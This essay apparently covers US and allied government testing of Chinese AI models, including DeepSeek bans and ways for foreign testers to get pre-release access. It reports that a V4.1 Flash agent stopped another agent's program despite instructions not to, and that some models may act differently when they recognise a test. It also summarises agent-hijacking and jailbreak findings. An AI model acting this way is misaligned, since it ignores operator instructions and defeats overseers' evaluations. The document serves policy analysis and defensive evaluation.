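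This could influence a test without anyone falsifying a result. Officials choose which models to test, what to compare them with and which findings go in the headline. In the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, one American model cost 35 percent less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. NIST summarized this more broadly, saying that DeepSeek lagged behind American models in cost. A year later, the House committees listed low cost as a main reason American companies choose Chinese models. Prices and models had changed by then, but comparing DeepSeek with a different American model could also have changed the 2025 headline.

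CAISI's measurements look more trustworthy than the statements made about them. CAISI reported GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks and GLM-5.3's short lag in hacking, although neither result helps to sell American models. British and Japanese tests broadly agree with its hacking results. A foreign government or a company choosing a model should give more weight to the figures than to a minister's summary, especially when another country's institute has found something similar.

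Faster publication would leave less time for such checks. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, according to a translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026). The assessment would cover jailbreaks and agent hijacking, which testers can often check quickly. But a rushed ability score can be far too low, as it was in the Japanese institute's first run with GLM-5.3. A department that wanted to show that American AI dominates would have had little reason to question the low score.

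## Warnings to users and buyers

Users of a Chinese model can protect themselves even if its developer changes nothing, provided they know what to do. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek described real dangers and named the affected versions, but left readers to work out the remedies. Official bans on DeepSeek rest mainly on other concerns, and there appears to be no public evidence of how much the evaluation influenced companies or individuals.

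### What a warning needs to contain

A user needs to know the exact version of the model, how the testers ran it, what can go wrong, who could be harmed and what to do. How the testers ran it matters because a hosted service and a downloaded copy carry different risks. Anything typed into DeepSeek's own app goes to servers in China. A hospital that runs a downloaded copy on its own computers avoids that, but the copy may be just as easy for an attacker to hijack.

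| What users need to know | What CAISI published in September 2025 | What was missing from NIST's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Nothing, though the headline refers to DeepSeek's models in general |
| Hosted or self-run | CAISI ran the weights itself | Any mention of this |
| The risk | Hijacked agents, jailbreaks, misleading political answers | Actual rates for hijacking and political answers, which appear only as ratios |
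| Who is at risk | Application developers, consumers and national security | Which developers and which consumers |
| What to do | No advice | All of it |

The detail about self-run weights comes from *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025). A business that read only the announcement could easily have assumed the results described DeepSeek's app.

NIST's most useful finding was that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow an attacker's planted instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials. Ticong adds that DeepSeek R1 tried to send out two-factor security codes in 37 percent of tests, compared with 4 percent for the American models.

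These rates are more helpful than the ratio. If an agent reads ten emails with planted instructions, and each has an independent 37 percent chance of hijacking it, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 percent. At 4 percent per email, it is still about 34 percent. A company that switches to an American model therefore reduces the danger but should also restrict what its agent can do.

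The users at risk of hijacking are those whose agents can take actions and also read outside material, such as the emails, websites and code repositories in NIST's examples. Someone who pastes in a letter and asks for better wording faces little risk. A short warning could have covered this: anyone whose agent runs on R1-0528 and reads outside email should keep passwords away from it and have a person approve what it sends.

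According to Ticong, V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese government narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI ran the weights itself, so users cannot avoid the problem by running their own copy.

How often a model agrees with Chinese Communist Party talking points can depend heavily on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot's model agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI used a larger set of questions than in its DeepSeek evaluation, so these percentages are not comparable with those for V3.1. A publisher that uses such a model to write Chinese-language news summaries should have an editor check the summaries, but a programmer can probably ignore the finding.

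### What is known about newer DeepSeek models

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, covers ability and cost but has no results on hijacking or political answers. A company that replaced V3.1 with V4 Pro therefore cannot tell from it whether either problem has improved.

Other testers have filled part of the gap. The research organization FAR.AI attacked V4 Pro's safeguards through DeepSeek's official service. *Security Stress Test* reports that its three types of attack succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time and that the model kept nearly all its skill under attack. A business with a public chatbot therefore has reason to add its own filter, whether it uses DeepSeek's service or runs its own copy of the model.

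AsiaOne reports that in one long task in Fangcun's October test, V4.1 Flash stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere. Anyone who runs this model as an agent should keep it away from other programs that matter.

Chinese models also differ from one another, and GLM-5.2 seemed harder to hijack than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. A buyer who heard only Commerce Secretary Lutnick's warning about "foreign AI" would not know this and might choose the wrong Chinese model or reject a suitable one.

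### Official bans and purchasing rules

Governments can forbid their staff to use a product. The US Department of Homeland Security did so on July 24, 2026, when it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek products and remove those they had. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), a blog post about the official notice, explains that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek. Agencies had 60 days to request an exception, for example because removing a product would disrupt critical work.

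*DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) notes that the department kept the order from the public until October. For almost three months, the order could protect government systems, but private companies could not use it as a warning.

CAISI's evaluation probably did not prompt the order. The department's main concern was that DeepSeek could pass sensitive data to China. The department also wrote that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities," according to The Express Tribune's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* (2026). Bot Mutiny lists three sources from the order's footnotes, which are DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House committee report and a security company's study of DeepSeek's iPhone app. That list may be incomplete, but the department's concerns don't depend on CAISI's measurements.

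Many restrictions on DeepSeek came before CAISI's evaluation. Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) described a wave of them in February 2025, seven months before CAISI published it. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers the same month, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* says NASA and the US Navy told employees not to use it.

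CAISI's findings gave supporters of a ban another argument. Representative Darin LaHood hoped they would win more votes for the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). But LaHood had already warned about DeepSeek in February.

The July order's wording seems to ban products that run DeepSeek's weights even if an American supplier hosts them on American servers, in which case government data need not go to China. The hijacking results would have been a good basis for this part of the order, because the risk of hijacking justifies it better than the risk of data transfer does. Agencies may still struggle to identify such products, as Udinmwen (2026) also points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*. Help-desk software, for instance, may not reveal which model writes the answers.

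Governments can also test products before they buy them. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI for federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* explains that the work supports USAi, a platform that agencies use to try out and buy AI tools. Bordoloi's *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that more than 25 agencies were using USAi by June and that GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year.

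This could make test results matter to officials who would never read a CAISI report. If GSA required every agent to pass a hijacking test, a supplier would have to fix a weak product or lose the sale. But an agreement to help with testing is weaker than that requirement, and GSA also wants agencies to adopt AI faster. The July order already excludes DeepSeek, so the agreement is more likely to affect which of the permitted products agencies choose.

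### What companies and individuals do

The July order does not apply to private companies or individuals, so they can weigh the risks against the price. Federal contractors could eventually lose that choice, because regulators might extend a DeepSeek ban to all of them, as Inside Global Tech noted in 2025.

CAISI's own results make DeepSeek look attractive on price. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most competitive on cost. Across the seven, V4 Pro ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive. A small software company may reasonably accept a higher risk of hijacking for that saving, especially if its product never reads outside material.

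The available figures show heavy use of DeepSeek both before and after CAISI's warning of September 30, 2025.

| Period | Measure of use | Before or after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | Downloads of DeepSeek models from sharing platforms rose nearly 1,000 percent (NIST) | Before |
| First four weeks after V3.1's release in 2025 | 97.5 million queries on OpenRouter, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model in the comparison received in its first month (Ticong) | Before |
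| Week after October 17, 2026 | V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, with about 33.6 trillion tokens (AsiaOne) | After |

A rise of 1,000 percent means eleven times as many downloads, but the count starts in the month DeepSeek released R1, when the company was much less well known. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and a few companies running agents all day can use enormous numbers of them. OpenRouter also attracts developers who compare models and prices. A bank that dropped DeepSeek because of CAISI's findings might never have used OpenRouter, in which case its decision would not affect the ranking.

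No public study appears to isolate the effect of a warning about an AI model. Rising use alone does not prove that CAISI's warning failed. If use doubled after the warning but would otherwise have tripled, the warning reduced it by a third. A warning can also make people safer without reducing use. For example, a company that removes its DeepSeek agent's access to passwords is safer but still counts as a DeepSeek user.

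A comparison of DeepSeek's growth after September 2025 with that of a Chinese model CAISI had not tested would be hard to interpret, because DeepSeek released new versions and cut its prices at about the same time. Use also varies a great deal between models even when CAISI has issued no warning. A month after its release, before CAISI had published its evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads from Hugging Face as R1 had at the same age. A better experiment would be to show CAISI's findings to a random half of a group of business customers, then compare which models the two halves chose and what they allowed their agents to do.

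### How far to trust government tests

Lutnick's statement that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind" claims more than CAISI's measurements support. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and hacking. But in other fields, DeepSeek was close to the American models or ahead of some of them. NIST listed these scores again when it published the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation.

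| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

V3.1 beat Claude Opus 4 in mathematics and narrowly in science. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model of the four with published weights, on every test in the table except hacking. That comparison was the most relevant one for a company that wanted to run a model on its own servers, and "trailing far behind" described the result poorly.

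CAISI's official mission gives skeptics another reason for doubt. NIST tasks the center with helping ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards and with guarding American technology from foreign regulation it considers unnecessary. A buyer in Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably wonder whether such a center would publicize an American model's weaknesses as prominently as a foreign model's. On the other hand, CAISI published the low cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro only seven months after NIST announced that DeepSeek lagged on cost.

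In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford, a developer of AI models, objects that CAISI's 2025 evaluation contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft by DeepSeek's models. CAISI showed that outside attackers could trick the models into giving away data, not that DeepSeek had built them to spy. The evaluation therefore does not directly support the Homeland Security Department's suggestion of malware, though ordinary benchmarks could miss a well-hidden backdoor.

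China's foreign ministry responded to the July order by accusing the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security," according to Bot Mutiny. This criticism concerns US motives and does not dispute CAISI's measurements. Some Chinese engineers have treated weak safeguards as a real problem. Ticong reports that Huawei and Zhejiang University modified DeepSeek-R1 to make DeepSeek-R1-Safe, which Huawei says blocks nearly all common threats.

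Tests by countries other than the United States should be easier to believe, since a British or Japanese institute gains little when an American company wins a customer. There appears to be no study of whether buyers trust them more. A joint test is weaker confirmation than it seems if both institutes use the same setup, since they could then make the same mistake. Japan tested GLM-5.3 separately, which reduces this risk. But Britain and Japan are both American allies, so a Chinese customer may not consider either neutral. Criticism from Fangcun or Concordia AI may be more convincing to Chinese customers.

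Because DeepSeek's weights are published, a company that doubts CAISI's findings can download the same version and repeat a public hijacking test on its own computers. It cannot repeat CAISI's private tests, so CAISI would do well to include tests that anyone can run in warnings meant to persuade foreigners.

### How quickly a warning ages

The 2025 finding that GPT-5 mini cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's V3.1 was out of date almost immediately. Crypto News Navigator's *The US government labels DeepSeek a national security risk* reports, citing the testing firm Artificial Analysis, that DeepSeek had just released newer versions that performed as well as V3.1 at less than half the price. If those versions used as many tokens as V3.1, they were at least 23 percent cheaper than GPT-5 mini.

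Other findings stay valid longer. A downloaded copy of R1-0528 will be as easy to hijack in 2027 as it was in 2025, unless its owner alters it or adds protection. DeepSeek can make the old result irrelevant to users of its hosted service by replacing the model there. The concern about data reaching China applies to every version on DeepSeek's servers, so the Homeland Security Department did not need to test each one.

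Bans on a whole company therefore still apply when a new model appears, but they apply even if that model is safer. Warnings about a single version are fairer but need constant renewal. NIST's 2025 announcement, last updated on November 20 of that year, covers only DeepSeek's R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. By October 2026, developers on OpenRouter had moved to V4.1 Flash, for which NIST lists no CAISI evaluation.

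CAISI took five weeks to publish its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking, which is too slow for a developer that updates its models every month or two. CAISI could run a small, fixed set of hijacking and political questions on each new version within days, while slower tests of ability continue. It could then list the results by version on a dated public page, mark the untested versions, and tell users which precautions to keep until those versions are tested.

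## Ways to gain access before release

Foreign testers could gain access to a model earlier in five ways. The easiest is for the developer to pause between launching the hosted model and releasing its weights. This needs only the developer's consent, and Moonshot and Z.ai have each tried it. The hardest is for American and Chinese government institutes to test each other's unreleased models. The 2026 talks between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have produced no public agreement to do so.

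| Route | Who would have to agree | What testers would see | What exists in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pause before weight release | The developer | The hosted product, with its filters on | Single pauses by Moonshot and Z.ai, separate approvals at DeepSeek |
| Testers in the developer's own country | The developer, the tester and probably their government | Whatever the developer allows, while foreigners get only results or methods | Commissioned tests in China, no known early sharing abroad |
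| Reciprocal testing by government institutes | Both governments and the developers | Anything from a filtered interface to the weights | Talks about testing methods |
| Third country or international body | The developer, the host and in practice both rival governments | The same range, while the rival gets only agreed findings | British early access to American models |
| Market law | Lawmakers, and developers that want the market | Whatever the regulator can demand | The EU AI Act |

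### A standard pause

A developer that pauses before releasing its weights gives away no secrets, because foreign institutes test the model through the same service its customers use. But during the pause, another company may publish a stronger model and win over users who want to run their own copy. A pause that all the major Chinese developers observed would reduce this disadvantage, but for now each company decides for itself.

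UK AISI and CAISI took seven of the 11 days available for Kimi K3 to publish a narrow result. At that pace, a 14-day pause would leave the developer one week to read the findings, retrain the model and test it again. The 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice would leave about three weeks.

A refusal during the pause may also come from a filter that downloaded copies will not have. The developer could solve this by giving known institutes a second interface with the filters off. It could also name someone to receive their findings and promise not to close their accounts for attacking the safeguards. None of this needs a treaty, but it would do little for Chinese testers, since American developers keep the weights of most of their leading models private.

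### Testers in the developer's own country

DeepSeek has already commissioned Concordia AI in Beijing to test one of its models, though the results probably came after release. With earlier access, Concordia could run tests for foreign institutes before release without giving them access to the model. For example, CAISI could send Concordia a set of agent-hijacking tests and get back only the score.

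DeepSeek would have to trust Concordia to keep everything else private, and the Chinese government would have to tolerate the exchange. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities already restrict part of it, because they forbid passing undisclosed flaws to foreign organizations other than the maker of the affected product. If the model found a new flaw in an American browser during the tests, Concordia could warn the browser's maker but not CAISI. It is unclear whether the rules also cover a method of getting around a model's refusals.

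CAISI would also need a reason to believe the score. It can run the same tests itself once the weights are public. If Concordia's early scores matched CAISI's later ones for several models in a row, officials could reasonably act on the next early score.

Sharing testing methods takes less trust than sharing test results. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) describes an October event at the Brookings Institution, where Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on how to evaluate the risk of losing control of a model and how to test models that may behave differently when they recognize a test. China and the United States both have these problems and can discuss them without revealing a model. Some methods would still stay private, because a technique that brings out a model's best hacking performance is also useful to hackers.

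### What Trump and Xi agreed

American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from nonstate actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* notes that Trump's remarks suggested the two had discussed little about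 AI beyond shared safety standards.

The dialogue first met in September, during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents, according to both Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) and the White House. According to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. In mid-November, the public still did not know who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)).

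Treasury Secretary Bessent addressed testing most directly on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release." Such an exchange would teach each side how the other tests models, but it would not give either side access to the other's models.

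Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Afterwards, Bessent stressed their agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which mentions no agreement on testing models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on AI safety but does not explain what the guardrails are, so it is weak evidence of a commitment on testing. The leaders planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

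The talks have therefore produced a forum for discussing testing and, at least nominally, a channel for incident warnings. The channel could be useful if a released model started causing damage across borders, but it would not give CAISI a reason to examine GLM-5.3 before launch or Z.ai a reason to allow that.

### Why reciprocal testing is further off

Even if both leaders wanted reciprocal testing, the US government could not simply promise China early access to OpenAI's next model. CAISI gets early access mainly because companies volunteer it. After the June export order against Anthropic, an American company would probably also want written permission before showing an unreleased model to Chinese officials.

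Chips are the obvious thing to offer China in return for access, and Belfield's plan is built around them. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should reject any deal that eases chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety commitments. The administration has also been moving away from such a deal. It tightened the rules on rented chips days before the Shenzhen summit, and Bessent called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, as AsiaOne reports. Without chips, the United States has little to trade except early access to its own models, which it has strong reasons to protect.

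Experts at the Brookings event wanted to start with smaller steps. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, proposed "selective sharing," beginning with limited information about worrying incidents, some of it already public. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a model for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic. These modest steps would let institutes compare results before anyone had to hand over a model.

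### What a rival's tester could learn

Deep access can expose trade secrets as well as help an attacker. Charnock and colleagues warn that log-probabilities can reveal details such as the model's size and architecture. Testers who work with several companies can also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. If the tester is a government institute, the developer has to consider that the findings may reach that government's spies.

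This risk is much greater for some developers than for others. If Z.ai is about to publish a model's weights, a foreign institute that gets them two weeks early learns little that it would not soon learn anyway. OpenAI does not plan to publish the weights of its leading models, so a stolen copy would stay valuable for much longer. Equal access would therefore be riskier for American companies than for Chinese ones. A workable bargain might be unequal, with CAISI getting Chinese weights a few weeks early and a Chinese institute getting filtered access to an American model before launch.

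Early access to weights can do harm even if the weights will soon be public. An institute that found a reliable way to hijack agents running on GLM-5.3 could hide the method from Z.ai, and the institute's government could use it once companies had adopted the model. A developer can never be sure that a foreign tester has reported everything it found.

Testers could work on the developer's premises, using the developer's machines, which would record everything they did. Charnock and colleagues point to document review rooms, escorts and personnel screening, which other industries routinely use. These measures make it hard to steal the weights, but they don't stop a tester from remembering a weakness. Testing this way would also expose the tester's private tasks to the developer.

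Two institutes can avoid the need for a visit by sharing test sets. They agree on the tasks, each tests its own country's models, and they exchange the scores. Neither sees the other's models, so each has to trust the other's scores. A developer that knows the tasks can train its model on them. Keeping some tasks sealed until the model is finished would help, but both sides would need to trust whoever held them. Governments would also be reluctant to share some of the most important tests, such as those on biological weapons, because the questions may be dangerous.

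Cryptographic tools may eventually reduce the need for trust. A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, could run a test while hiding the model from the tester and the tasks from the developer. A zero-knowledge proof could let a developer prove that a particular model produced a result without revealing the model. Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them at scale.

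### Checking that the released model is the tested one

A developer could pass a test by submitting a tamer model than the one it plans to release. In a similar case in April 2025, which involved no rival state, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, where it reached second place. LMArena later said Meta should have made clearer that it had customized this version to appeal to users. The downloadable version ranked about 30 places lower.

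If the developer publishes the model's weights, it is possible to check whether they are the same weights that were tested. During the test, the tester computes a hash of the weight files, a short code that changes if the files change. After the release, anyone can compute the hash of the downloaded files and compare the two. A match means that the files are almost certainly identical. A mismatch shows only that something changed, which could be a repair the tester asked for, so the tester would have to repeat the important tests.

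If the model runs on the developer's servers, however, the tester cannot be sure that the server has loaded the files behind the hash. It would do better to compare behavior. The tester sends a set of private requests before release, records the answers, and sends the same requests to the published model. Suppose the tamer version refuses 5 percent of the requests that the released one answers. With 60 randomly chosen requests, the chance of catching at least one difference is:

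1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

In practice the tester would need more requests, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Log-probabilities would make the comparison more precise.

Both checks would miss a model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test, since the developer could release exactly the files it submitted. They also provide less assurance about closed models, because a developer can change a hosted model or its filters at any time. Testers would have to keep repeating the comparison.

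### A third country or an international body

A tester outside the rivalry could see the model and tell the rival government only what both sides had agreed to share. UK AISI has the expertise to do this, and Chatham House wants Britain to use that expertise to direct attention to what models can do. It also advises Britain not to follow any tighter American restrictions on Chinese AI. But UK AISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI, so a Chinese developer could reasonably expect anything it showed the British to reach the Americans. American companies might also share less with UK AISI if it worked closely with Chinese developers.

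Singapore might be more acceptable to both governments. It has close ties with China and belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes that Belfield described in 2024, which included the United States and Britain but not China. A Singaporean institute could tell the two governments only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. They would first have to agree on that threshold, and the institute would become an attractive target for both countries' spies.

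Belfield's proposed international agency would begin with evaluations and later monitor countries' safeguards and try out data center inspections. Belfield expects such institutions to take years or decades to build. Disagreement between China and the United States over global governance is another obstacle. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance," as Stan reports. In Shenzhen, Xi urged coordination on safety while Trump opposed global rules (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

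China has also started its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House describes as an attempt to counterbalance American influence over AI norms. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to send it an unreleased model.

National bodies could still agree on common tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modeled on the financial industry's self-regulator. Clark writes that companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, and formal rules could follow if the process worked. Hassabis sees the body as a starting point for international standards. The body would not by itself give foreigners access, but common protocols would make it easier for one country to use another's results.

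The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026 is broader but weaker. Six countries signed it, including France and Canada, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines or common risk limits. Signatories could also use the phrase "where appropriate" to refuse a foreign tester.

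### What European law can require

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator legal power over any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes this risk if a model's training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can designate other models based on their abilities or reach.

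Under Article 55, developers of these models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not require an outside tester. The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, generally calls for one, with exceptions for models similar to others already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator. The tester's access must be "appropriate", but Charnock and colleagues note that the Code does not specify what this means in practice. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer.

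The Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself or bring in independent experts if the documents it receives are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Article 92 lets the Commission demand access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission can then order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

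These powers are much less certain before launch. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the computing threshold, so the AI Office may hear about it during training. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, so it is doubtful that the AI Office could demand access to an unreleased one. It has a clearer right to act once a model launches as a hosted service, which may happen before the weights are released, but it must first consult a board of member states and give the developer a deadline. A two-week pause between hosted launch and weight release would leave little time for these steps.

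Publishing the weights of a model with systemic risk does not exempt it. A Chinese developer must also appoint a representative in the EU before offering such a model there. Some capable models may still fall below the threshold. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3 gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold. Newer models may well exceed it.

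An order to withdraw a model would not affect copies already downloaded, and a company with few European customers could simply stay out of the EU market. Tencent's licenses for some of its Hunyuan models, for example, exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. The EU could then lose its influence over a developer and still face the model's risks.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The AI Office does not appear to have publicly used them to obtain a Chinese model, although it could have made a confidential request. CAISI and UK AISI would not automatically see the results of such a request, because the Commission can share confidential information with foreign regulators only under a confidentiality arrangement. Chinese market law gives China's testers even less access, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there.
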